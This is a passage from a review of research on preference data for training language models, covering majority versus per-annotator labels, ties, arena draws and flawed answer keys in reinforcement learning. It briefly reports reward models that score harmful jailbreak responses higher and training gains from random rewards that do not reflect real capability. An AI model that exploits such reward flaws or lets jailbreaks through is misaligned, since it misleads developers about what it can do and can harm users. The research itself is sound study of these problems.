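Zhang and colleagues then trained Bradley-Terry reward models either on majority labels or on every annotator's vote as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the response it ranked higher, which cannot fall below 0.5. A pair was "agreed" if no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and "strongly diverging" if each response had at least one annotator who significantly preferred it.

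| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority | MultiPref, every vote | HelpSteer2, majority | HelpSteer2, every vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 0.786 | 0.669 | 0.751 | 0.718 |
| Tied | 0.663 | 0.580 | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Diverging | 0.798 | 0.663 | 0.722 | 0.678 |
| Strongly diverging | 0.820 | 0.690 | 0.731 | 0.694 |

On MultiPref, the majority-trained model was slightly more confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones. The model trained on every vote was 12 to 14 points less confident about both kinds, but its confidence was still similar for the two. On HelpSteer2, both models were only 3 or 4 points less confident about diverging pairs than about agreed ones.

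For a single pair, the algebra predicts a small reward gap when the vote is close. For a new pair, a reward model has to predict from the text alone that people will disagree, and these models mostly couldn't. Their lower confidence also wouldn't protect minority views in later training. A probability of 0.663 corresponds to a reward gap of 0.68. If the chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response and β = 0.1, that gap would lead it to favor the higher-ranked response by nearly 900 to 1.

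### A reward with a spread

A single number also can't distinguish a response that everyone finds acceptable from one that some people love and others hate. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a distributional reward model, which predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution of rewards for each response. The difference in reward between two responses therefore has a distribution as well. They treat a difference between −0.5 and 0.5 as a tie, a larger difference below 1.5 as a slight preference, and a difference of 1.5 or more as a significant preference. They train the model so that the predicted share of each judgment matches the share of annotators who made it.

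Suppose A's mean reward is 0.5 higher than B's. In both cases below, half of the annotators should prefer A, but the spread determines what the other half think.

| Standard deviation of the difference | Prefer A | Tie | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 48% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 13% | 37% |

The researchers tested whether the models could detect disagreement by measuring AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random diverging pair as more divisive than a random agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. On MultiPref, the majority-trained Bradley-Terry model scored 0.458 and the distributional model scored 0.615. On HelpSteer2, a version that predicts the full spread of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648, about 0.16 above the Bradley-Terry models. The model with a mean and variance was as accurate as the standard ones at picking the response that annotators preferred.

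An AUROC of 0.615 is still low. If a developer used this model to find diverging pairs, it would rank an agreed pair above a diverging one almost 40% of the time.

### Divisive prompts in a benchmark with an AI judge

AI judges show the same tendency as reward models. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 73.8% of diverging pairs and 73.1% of pairs on which people agreed. When people disagreed about whether complying with a risky request was better than refusing it, the judge chose the compliant response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. For underspecified prompts, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several readings and 6.94 to responses that asked the user what they meant.

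The researchers used their distributional model to look for divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses an AI judge to evaluate responses to real user requests. They read the 50 prompts it rated most divisive, about 5% of the total. On 21 of them, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred compliance every time. Another eight prompts were underspecified. In six of those, one model asked for clarification, and that model lost five of the six comparisons.

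Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts, but they did not recalculate the leaderboard without them. Removing them would probably change average scores only slightly. If refusing lowered a model's score by five points out of 10 on each of the 21 prompts, dropping them would raise its average by about 0.1, which could still change the order of two models with close scores. Dropping the prompts would also leave WildBench with fewer tests of when a model should refuse or ask a question.

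### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the general problem "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's income, mood or reading of the instructions. They prove that if people compare every pair of responses equally often, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often, on average, people prefer it to each of the others.

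The winner can be a response that most people rank below another. Suppose 60 people rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

A is the first choice of 60% of people and beats both of its rivals, but B has the higher average win rate because everyone prefers it to C. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these votes gives B a reward about 0.31 higher than A's. A chatbot that starts with no preference among the three and is trained on these rewards with β = 0.1 would give B about 95% of the time. Without C in the comparisons, A would have had the higher reward, so the ranking depends partly on which weak responses the developer included.

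A response can get the highest reward even if almost no one ranks it first. If 48 people rank the responses A, C, B, another 48 rank them B, C, A, and four rank C first, then C beats both A and B by 52 to 48 and gets the highest reward. C may be a sensible compromise or a bland answer that hardly anyone wanted.

Comparisons also leave out how much a person prefers one response to the other. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of value from reading about it and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant is worth 3.2 units to the average user, but most users prefer responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons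 alone. They also warn that giving more weight to strong preferences would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme ones.

Under the Borda count, annotators may also gain by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 people who favor A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win.

These results concern an idealized model with unlimited data, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that hidden context affects real reward models. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset combines judgments of which response is more helpful with judgments of which is less harmful, and a reward model trained on both isn't given the instruction each annotator had. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on harmlessness judgments scored the harmful response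 higher 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for the model trained on both sets. Dropping the helpfulness data would not have worked, though, because the harmlessness model predicted helpfulness judgments no better than chance. The rate fell from 25.1% to 13.4% when the researchers used a distributional model and scored each response near the bottom of its predicted range, which penalizes responses that are good by one standard and bad by the other. This model's helpfulness accuracy was only 2 points below that of the standard combined model.

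### How much disagreement is carelessness?

Defenders of majority labels argue that much disagreement comes from carelessness and that voting removes it. Suppose 90% of people really prefer A, but 30% of votes are random clicks. A then gets 78% of the votes. Training on every vote gives a reward gap of 1.27 instead of the correct 2.20, while a majority of five annotators picks A about 93% of the time, close to the true 90%. But A would get the same share of votes if 78% of people really preferred it and nobody clicked at random, and in that case the majority vote would exaggerate their preference.

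Random noise does little harm to the ranking even without a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the noise affects every response alike, Bradley-Terry training still ranks the responses by average value. This guarantee doesn't extend to noise that varies with the response, such as when annotators miss errors more often in long answers.

Comparison data certainly contain some noise. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, people judged 75 pairs twice and chose the same side 68% of the time. We would expect that rate if each judgment matched the person's settled view 80% of the time. People repeated their choice 74% of the time when their preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The sample is too small to be sure of this difference, but it suggests that some of the inconsistency comes from people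 barely preferring either response rather than from carelessness.

Noise on this scale could explain disagreements that look like real differences between groups. For MultiPref, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, examined the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. That figure would be about 9% if there were no ties and every annotator independently picked the better response 82% of the time, so two matching votes are weak evidence of a shared taste. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate-speech labels, likewise accepts that a two-to-one split may mean only that one person misread the post.

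*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models improved substantially on every benchmark when they trained on verified preferences with clear annotation rules. But it describes some preferences as "inherently ill-defined", which more checking would not fix.

Direct comparisons show little difference in accuracy between reward models trained on the majority vote and those trained on every vote. Zhang and colleagues found that majority-trained Bradley-Terry models picked the preferred response 66.3% of the time on MultiPref and 68.3% on HelpSteer2, compared with 64.8% and 67.8% for models trained on every vote. These gaps are too small to mean much with about 500 test pairs.

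*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared small reward models trained on vote shares with ones trained on majority labels, using two benchmarks, RewardBench and PPE-P. Training on vote shares is equivalent to using every vote when all pairs have the same number of annotators. With MultiPref as training data, switching from vote shares to majority labels raised accuracy on RewardBench from 71.7% to 75.9% but lowered it on PPE-P from 59.3% to 57.1%. The bigger problem with majority labels was overconfidence. On PPE-P, they raised the Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, from 0.236 to 0.295, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would score by always answering 50%.

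The two versions did about equally well when Fang and colleagues used them to pick the best of several responses. When they used each version to train a chatbot with reinforcement learning, the chatbot rewarded by the majority-trained model soon got worse, as scored by a larger reward model. This makes sense because picking the best response depends only on the order of the rewards, while reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them.

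Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, found a larger benefit from keeping disagreement. They fine-tuned seven language models directly on 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, without a separate reward model. Using every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority labels. Having more data may explain part of the difference, since majority voting leaves at most one rating per response, but averaging the ratings also leaves one per response and still reduced toxicity by 0.229. The average still reflects a minority that found a response toxic, which the majority label discards. This result is only indirect evidence about reward models, because a model can become less toxic without accurately capturing what people prefer.

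On balance, the experiments favor keeping every vote, mainly because it makes the reward model less overconfident. Majority labels are easier to defend when a pair has one correct answer and annotators make independent mistakes. A developer can find out which situation applies by asking the same annotators to judge some pairs again. In the example where A gets 78% of the votes, people with firm tastes would repeat their choices every time, while the group with 30% random clicks would repeat them about 75% of the time.

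## Should tied or nearly tied comparisons be dropped, softened or kept?

When two responses are about equally good, a developer can drop the pair, record a tie or a soft label, or keep it with one response marked as better. A tie means that a rater finds neither response better, while raters who split their votes may have firm but opposite preferences, yet both cases can end up as a soft label of 50%. Most experiments on this question use pairs that are close in quality, often according to a model's scores, so they are weaker evidence about pairs that people disagree about.

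### What a forced choice loses

In one comparison from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The assistant asks what kind of running interests the user in one response, and what kind of program the user wants in the other. The first response is labeled as preferred, but ten reward models trained on the data scored it only 0.0027 higher on average. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) use this pair in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* to argue that raters should be able to declare a tie.

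Statisticians extended the Bradley-Terry formula to cover ties more than fifty years ago. Let d again be the reward gap, r_A − r_B. In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967,

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + k e^(−d))

P(B wins) = 1 / (1 + k e^d)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The constant k is at least 1, and at k = 1 there are no ties. The idea is that raters can't perceive a difference below some threshold, here ln k, and call it a tie.

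Davidson's 1970 model is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2ν e^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν e^(−d/2) × P(A wins)

where ν (nu) is 0 if there are no ties. Davidson kept a property that Rao and Kupper's model lacks. Among the judgments that name a winner, the odds in favor of A are still e^d, as in the Bradley-Terry formula.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) sets k = 3 and ν = 1, so that equally good responses tie half the time. The table uses these values and a true reward gap of 2. The last two rows show what an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model would learn with unlimited data if raters who see no difference pick at random when forced to choose.

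| | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 71% | 53% |
| Tie | 25% | 39% |
| B wins | 4% | 7% |
| Gap learned if raters must choose | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Gap learned if tied judgments are dropped | 2.80 | 2.00 |

Liu and colleagues prove the result for forced choices under the Rao-Kupper model:

learned gap = d + ln[(2k + (1 + k²)e^(−d)) / (1 + k² + 2k e^(−d))]

When d is positive, the logarithm is negative, so the learned gap is too small. The error never exceeds ln((1 + k²)/(2k)), which is 0.51 at k = 3 and 0.96 at k = 5.

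Forced choices don't change the order of the rewards, because a larger true gap still produces a larger learned gap. They do shrink the gaps, which matters mainly in reinforcement learning. Under Davidson's model with ν = 1, forced choices halve every gap, and a developer could undo this by halving β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Under Rao and Kupper's model, small gaps shrink by about a quarter and large ones by a smaller proportion, so no single change to β would correct them all.

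Dropping the tied judgments gives the correct gap under Davidson's model but exaggerates it under Rao and Kupper's. A developer can tell which model fits better only if the raters were allowed to declare ties.

Assuming that raters break ties at random probably makes forced choices look better than they are. If raters instead pick the longer response, the reward model will learn to prefer length.

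### Why a 50% label differs from dropping the pair

If a soft label gives A a share p of the preferences, the loss is the same as when a developer trains on every vote:

−p ln P − (1 − p) ln(1 − P)

Training adjusts the gap in proportion to p − P, where p is the target share of preferences for A and P is the share that the reward model predicts. For a tie, p is 0.5. If the model currently gives A a lead of 2, then P is 0.88 and p − P is −0.38, so training shrinks the gap. For a tie, the adjustment is zero only when the gap is zero.

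A dropped pair adds nothing to the loss, so the gap between its two rewards depends on what the model learns from other pairs. A tie kept with a label of 0.5 pulls the two rewards together. If a reward model overrates long responses, keeping a tie between a long response and a short one helps correct that bias, while dropping the pair does not. But if raters chose "tie" because they hadn't read the responses, the label pulls the rewards together even when they should be far apart.

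A 0.5 label also doesn't fix the shrinkage that Liu and colleagues describe. It splits the loss equally between the two possible winners, as coin flips do on average. An ordinary reward model trained with 0.5 labels therefore learns the same reward gaps as one trained on forced choices, though with less random noise. Correcting them requires a model that treats a tie as a separate outcome.

### Ties in direct preference optimization

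Much of the evidence on ties comes from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method introduced in 2023 that trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO calculates a reward from how much training has changed the chatbot's own probabilities:

r(y) = β ln(π(y) / π_start(y))

π(y) is the chatbot's current probability of giving response y, and the formula leaves out a constant that cancels when you subtract one reward from another. If training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, A's reward exceeds B's by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14, at β = 0.1. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, so training on a pair makes the winner more likely relative to the loser.

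Developers have often dropped close pairs before using DPO. Chen and colleagues quote the makers of Llama 3, who discarded pairs with similar responses. To test this practice, Chen and colleagues trained models on two translation tasks and one summarization task. For the translation tasks, a model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair. The two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the higher-scoring one marked as the winner.

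Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse on all three tasks. It also kept the trained models closer to the starting model, as the theory predicts, since the ideal solution leaves the relative probabilities of two equally preferred responses unchanged. Adding the pairs no longer hurt performance when they were labeled as ties and the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model was used. This is a good reason not to invent winners for tied pairs, but a weaker reason not to drop them, because dropping them also avoids the damage and takes less compute.

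Liu and colleagues found a benefit from tie labels, but the labels came from language models because human ones were scarce. Llama 3 70B marked 847 of HH-RLHF's more than 160,000 pairs as ties, and Qwen2 72B marked 3,553, so what counts as a tie depends heavily on the judge. Ties this rare would hardly affect training, so the researchers built smaller training sets with larger shares of them. As the share rose, the chatbot trained with a tie model won more comparisons against an ordinary DPO chatbot, and it won clearly when every pair was a tie. DPO is easy to beat in that extreme case because it has only nearly arbitrary winners to learn from.

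They also tried to correct the shrunken gaps in the original data, which has no ties, by solving their formula for the true gap. With k = 5, the chatbot trained with this correction won 56% of decided comparisons against ordinary DPO according to one AI judge and 54% according to the other. They chose k = 5 because it gave the best test accuracy on a much smaller model, 60.4% versus 53.3% for DPO.

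Soft labels can do worse than hard ones in DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares the soft-label loss above with an alternative that multiplies the gap by 2p − 1 before calculating the usual loss:

−ln[1 / (1 + e^(−(2p − 1)d))]

The multiplier is 1 for a unanimous pair, 0.2 for a 60% label and 0 for a tie. Geometric averaging therefore treats an exact tie as if the developer had dropped it. The table shows the pull on the gap under each treatment. A positive number means the pull widens A's lead.

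| Treatment of the pair | Pull when the gap is 0 | Pull when the gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as a win for A | +0.50 | +0.12 |
| 60% label, soft-label loss | +0.10 | −0.28 |
| 60% label, geometric averaging | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Tie, soft-label loss | 0 | −0.38 |
| Tie, Davidson model | 0 | −0.23 |
| Tie, Rao-Kupper model | 0 | −0.67 |
| Tie, geometric averaging | 0 | 0 |
| Dropped | 0 | 0 |

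With a 60% label, the soft-label loss stops widening the gap at 0.41, while geometric averaging keeps widening it without limit. The push from geometric averaging is weaker than a hard label's while the gap is below about 2.5, and stronger above that.

In the experiments, a large Google model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels, and a smaller model was trained on them. The next table shows how often the trained model's responses beat PaLM 2-L's. Plasma Plan is a set of everyday planning tasks, and its skewed version leaves out comparisons with soft labels of 80% or more.

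| Training data | Hard labels | Soft-label loss | Geometric averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Plasma Plan | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Plasma Plan, skewed | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

The soft-label loss did worst where uncertain labels were most common. Yet on Plasma Plan it was, on average, the best of the three at predicting which of two responses the labeler preferred. The paper attributes this to the difference between reproducing preference shares and writing good responses. A model can match the shares accurately even if its most probable response is mediocre.

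This result and the previous section's finding that keeping every vote makes a reward model less overconfident can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A separate reward model only has to predict preferences well, and a later stage of training, which DPO lacks, uses its rewards to improve responses. The comparison also favors whatever PaLM 2-L rates highly, because a version of that model both labeled the data and judged the results.

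All three of these 2024 papers used models that are weak by current standards, and their results are mainly of historical interest. More recent experiments have focused on whether close pairs are worth training on at all.

### Is a close pair worth training on?

One argument for dropping close pairs comes from a simulation in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025). Luo, Ge and colleagues trained small networks on 16,384 comparisons between two options whose true rewards they knew. They made 10% to 80% of the comparisons ambiguous by replacing the true chance that an option would win with a random number between 40% and 60%. Regret, the reward lost by choosing according to the learned rewards instead of the true ones, grew with the share of ambiguous comparisons.

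Their theory supports the same conclusion. Suppose a reward model has a squared error of 0.001. Without any assumption about how clear people's preferences are, the upper bound on regret is proportional to the cube root of that error, 0.1. As preferences become perfectly clear, the bound approaches one proportional to the error itself, 0.001.

Luo and colleagues suggest that developers may need to filter out ambiguous pairs. But they did not train a network on the clear pairs alone, so the simulation doesn't test filtering. It shows only that clear comparisons are more useful than ambiguous ones. The true rewards of the altered pairs also stayed as far apart as before, so the pairs weren't real ties and their new labels were misleading. When two responses really are equally good, choosing either one loses no reward.

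Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?*, tested selection on real chatbot data. They scored each pair of responses by taking the difference between the rewards an outside reward model gave them and subtracting how strongly the chatbot itself already favored one of them. A pair with a reward difference of 3.0 and a chatbot preference of 0.5 scores 2.5, so the chatbot has a lot to learn from it. A near tie with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.1.

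The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on the top 40% of pairs, about 24,000, and compared them with models trained on a random 40%. Training on the top pairs raised the two models' scores by 2.5 and 6.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which an AI judges responses to open-ended requests. Choosing pairs only for a large gap in the outside rewards also beat random selection, but by less.

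Since both training sets were the same size, this shows only that near ties are less useful than other pairs. Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether near ties do harm. Gemma trained on 30,000 selected pairs beat Gemma trained on the full set of about 60,000 by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. But Huang and colleagues had selected the 30,000 from a pool that included newly written prompts, which may account for some of the gain.

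Strict filtering can also remove useful data. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) combined five public preference datasets, keeping only pairs that had a well-written prompt and a recorded winner that an independent reward model also preferred. In four of the datasets, the model agreed with the recorded winner on only 70–80% of pairs. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the 170,000 filtered pairs averaged 54.2 on 14 benchmarks, barely above the 54.0 it averaged with the best single dataset, and it scored lower on coding and following instructions. Adding back 20,000 pairs, including 3,000 with prompts of only average quality, raised the average to 56.0. This shows that a filter can improve the typical pair while leaving too few examples of some tasks, but it is indirect evidence about ties because the filters mostly targeted reversed winners and poor prompts.

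Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, argue that close pairs are useful if developers train on them differently. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs in which language models rated each response. About half of the pairs have ratings less than one point apart. When they trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs at a time, the results got worse as the ratings got closer. One possible reason is that DPO only has to widen the gap in likelihood between two responses, and when the responses are very similar, it can do this by making both less likely, including the good one.

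Their method, MixDPO, starts with DPO on the pairs that are further apart, then switches to supervised fine-tuning for the 7,387 closest pairs. Supervised fine-tuning trains the chatbot to reproduce the preferred response and ignores the other. The table compares MixDPO with ordinary DPO on every pair and with SelectiveDPO, an existing method that drops pairs it identifies as too difficult.

| Llama 3 8B | DPO on all pairs | SelectiveDPO | MixDPO |
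|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | 9.4% | 8.9% | 14.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | 16.8% | 30.4% | 36.7% |
| Arena-Hard | 20.4% | 20.5% | 16.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.94 | 5.82 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench but worst on Arena-Hard, so the paper's claim of consistent improvement is too strong. The gain also depends on treating only the closest pairs this way. When Pang and colleagues raised the cutoff from a rating difference of 0.5 points to 1.5 points, which covers about half the dataset, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 result fell to 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training.

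SelectiveDPO measures difficulty differently, so the fairest comparison is an experiment in which researchers kept the DPO stage the same and changed only how they handled the closest pairs. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses in those pairs gave a higher length-adjusted result than either dropping the pairs or continuing with DPO. This shows that responses in close pairs can be good training examples, but not that the comparison between them is useful, because fine-tuning never uses the losing response. Fine-tuning on the losing responses instead would test this, since they should work about equally well if the pairs are true ties.

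Dropping ties or keeping them sometimes makes little difference. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) trained world models, which predict how an environment will change after an action, from comparisons between two predictions. A program that knew the correct outcome chose the more accurate prediction, and when both were equally wrong, the researchers either excluded the pair or labeled it 0.5. Across three puzzle games and two training methods, including ties reduced the average error in three of the six cases, increased it in two and left it unchanged in one, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The ties were exact and the judge was perfect, so the result may not apply to chatbots and human raters.

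### What a draw means on a leaderboard

Arena leaderboards have to treat ties as well. On Chatbot Arena, a user sends a request to two anonymous models and then picks the better response or declares a draw. Elo ratings, which come from chess, change after each of these "battles" by

K(y − E)

where y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, E is the result expected from the current ratings, and K sets the size of the change. A model rated 100 points above its opponent has an expected result of 0.64. With K = 32, a draw costs it 4.5 points and gives the opponent 4.5. Chatbot Arena's version of Bradley-Terry ratings recorded a draw as a win and a loss at once, which has the same effect as a 0.5 label counted twice. Either way, a draw brings the two ratings closer together.

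Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether a draw is good evidence that two models are equally capable. They took about 160,000 battles from three arena datasets, 30–40% of which were draws. They went through the battles in order, predicting each result from the current ratings and then updating the ratings either after every battle or only after wins and losses.

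Ignoring draws when updating ratings made predictions slightly more accurate, even though the test still included draws. Averaged over the datasets, the relative improvement in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley-Terry, and 0.7% and 0.5% for two other rating systems. The absolute gains were small; on one dataset, for example, Bradley-Terry accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from having fewer updates.

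Draws seem to depend more on the request than on the models. Among 3,000 requests that GPT-4.1 scored for difficulty and subjectivity, draws were 37% more likely on the easiest requests and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. Draws were only 4–11% less likely even in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps between the two models' ratings. If both models can answer a simple factual question, a draw reveals little about which is better at harder ones.

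However, ignoring draws changes what a rating means. Suppose model A wins 9% of its battles with model B, loses 1% and draws the rest. If a draw counts as half a win, A scores 54%, an Elo lead of about 28 points. Without the draws, A wins 90% of the remaining battles, a lead of about 382 points. The larger lead reflects how often A wins when users notice a difference, and the smaller one also takes into account how seldom they notice one. Someone choosing between the two models therefore needs to know the share of draws as well, especially if A costs more.

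Tang and colleagues recommend that rating systems account for the properties of each request. This would be better than ignoring every draw, because a draw on a hard request may be evidence that the models are equally good.

Benchmarks can also test whether a reward model gives tied answers similar scores. RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark, includes questions with many equally valid answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 2.0, "blue" 1.8 and the wrong answer "brown" 0.5. It meets both conditions, because the correct answers are 0.2 apart and the lower one is 1.3 above "brown". If it gave "red" 4.0, "blue" 1.5 and "brown" 1.0, the order would still be right, but the correct answers would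 be 2.5 apart and "blue" only 0.5 above "brown". The model would then fail the second condition, and a chatbot trained on those rewards would learn to answer "red" nearly every time.

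## What happens when reinforcement learning uses a flawed answer key?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares each response with an answer key, and training makes matching responses more likely. RLVR doesn't use a reward model, so flaws in the key directly affect what the model learns. How much harm they do depends on the kind of flaw and on the answers the model already tends to give.

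### Scoring a response against its group

Many developers use RLVR with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method behind DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, describe how it works. The model writes a group of responses to one question, and the checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each response:

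advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. If a share q of the group matches the key, each matching response has an advantage of √((1 − q)/q) and each of the others has −√(q/(1 − q)).

Suppose a question asks when *The Simpsons* first aired. Both 1987 and 1989 are defensible, but the key lists only 1989, and the model gives each answer in eight of 16 responses. Then q is 1/2, and the advantages are +1 for 1989 and −1 for 1987. The update is as strong as if the eight 1987 responses had been wrong, so the model learns to say 1989 instead of 1987.

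Now suppose the key is wrong and one of the 16 responses matches it. The mean is 1/16, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the matching response has an advantage of about +3.9. The other 15 have −0.26 each, whether they are correct or nonsense. GRPO gives rare successes a large advantage because a model has the most to learn from the one time it solves a hard question, but it gives a rare match with a wrong key the same large advantage.

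If no response matches the wrong key, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. The advantages are also 0 if the developer gives every response half a point, since each reward then equals the group mean. Constant partial credit therefore has the same effect on the reward signal as dropping the question, except that the developer still has to generate the responses. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, filters out groups in which all the rewards are equal.

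Partial credit that depends on the answer changes the advantages. The table shows the advantages when six of 16 responses give the listed answer, six give another valid answer and four are wrong.

| Choice | Listed answer | Other valid answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave in | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Relabel, key changed to the other valid answer | −0.77 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Accept both | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
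| Half credit for the other valid answer | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Same credit for every response | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop | no update | no update | no update |

Half credit still makes the unlisted answer slightly less likely, because 0.5 is below the group's average reward of 0.56. In the earlier group, with eight responses for each valid answer and none wrong, half credit would leave the advantages unchanged. The rewards would be 1 and 0.5 instead of 1 and 0, but dividing by the smaller standard deviation would still give advantages of +1 and −1. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips that division, so half credit would halve the advantages.

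Accepting both answers is the fairest treatment in the table, but the model may still end up giving only one of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze an idealized version of GRPO and find that, among several correct answers, the one that starts out most probable gradually displaces the rest, because it appears in more responses and so is reinforced more.

### Gains from wrong and random rewards

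Some experiments seem to show that the answer key hardly matters. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO and five kinds of reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
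| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A label believed to be incorrect | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

To get incorrect labels, the researchers took the model's most common answer to each question and kept only the questions where that answer disagreed with the key. Training on these supposedly wrong answers scored within 5 points of training on the key's answers. To check the method, they set the chance of a random reward to zero. Every response then earned the same reward, and the model learned nothing.

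The gains from coin-flip rewards probably came from a habit the model already had. In 65% of its responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked through the problem by writing Python code it couldn't run. It was right 61% of the time when it did this and 28% when it didn't. After training with spurious rewards, it wrote code in over 90% of responses. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4% without any training.

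Random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits because GRPO limits how far each update can change the model's word probabilities, a step known as clipping. Random advantages average out to zero, but clipping skews the updates, on average, toward what the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer reliably produced the improvement.

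Spurious rewards rarely helped models from the Llama and OLMo families, which lacked a useful habit of this kind. Even for Qwen, rewarding correct answers worked clearly better on AIME 2025, a contest written after the models' training data ended. The 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* warns that large gains on Qwen can come from random rewards that "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". The paper is therefore weaker support for careless labeling than people sometimes think.

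### Were the wrong labels wrong?

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) disputes the result with incorrect labels. Zhu and Kang read 20 of the supposedly incorrect labels and found that eight were correct. Some questions had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had failed to recognize an equivalent answer in a different format.

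To clean the set, the study used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each question, then used a symbolic checker and GPT-5 to compare the labels with those lists. This excluded 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels and left 12,769 questions. Incomplete keys affected 9.0% of the original set, so more than half of the contamination came from ambiguous items. The remaining set may still contain correct labels, because GPT-5 Pro may have missed some valid answers. Also, if only 16.4% of the original labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would include eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time. If correct labels do remain, labels that are all wrong could do more harm than the study measured.

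Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the cleaned set scored lower than the same model trained on correct labels, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME contest problems and 8.5 on AMC contest problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Less noise did less harm, with a loss of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

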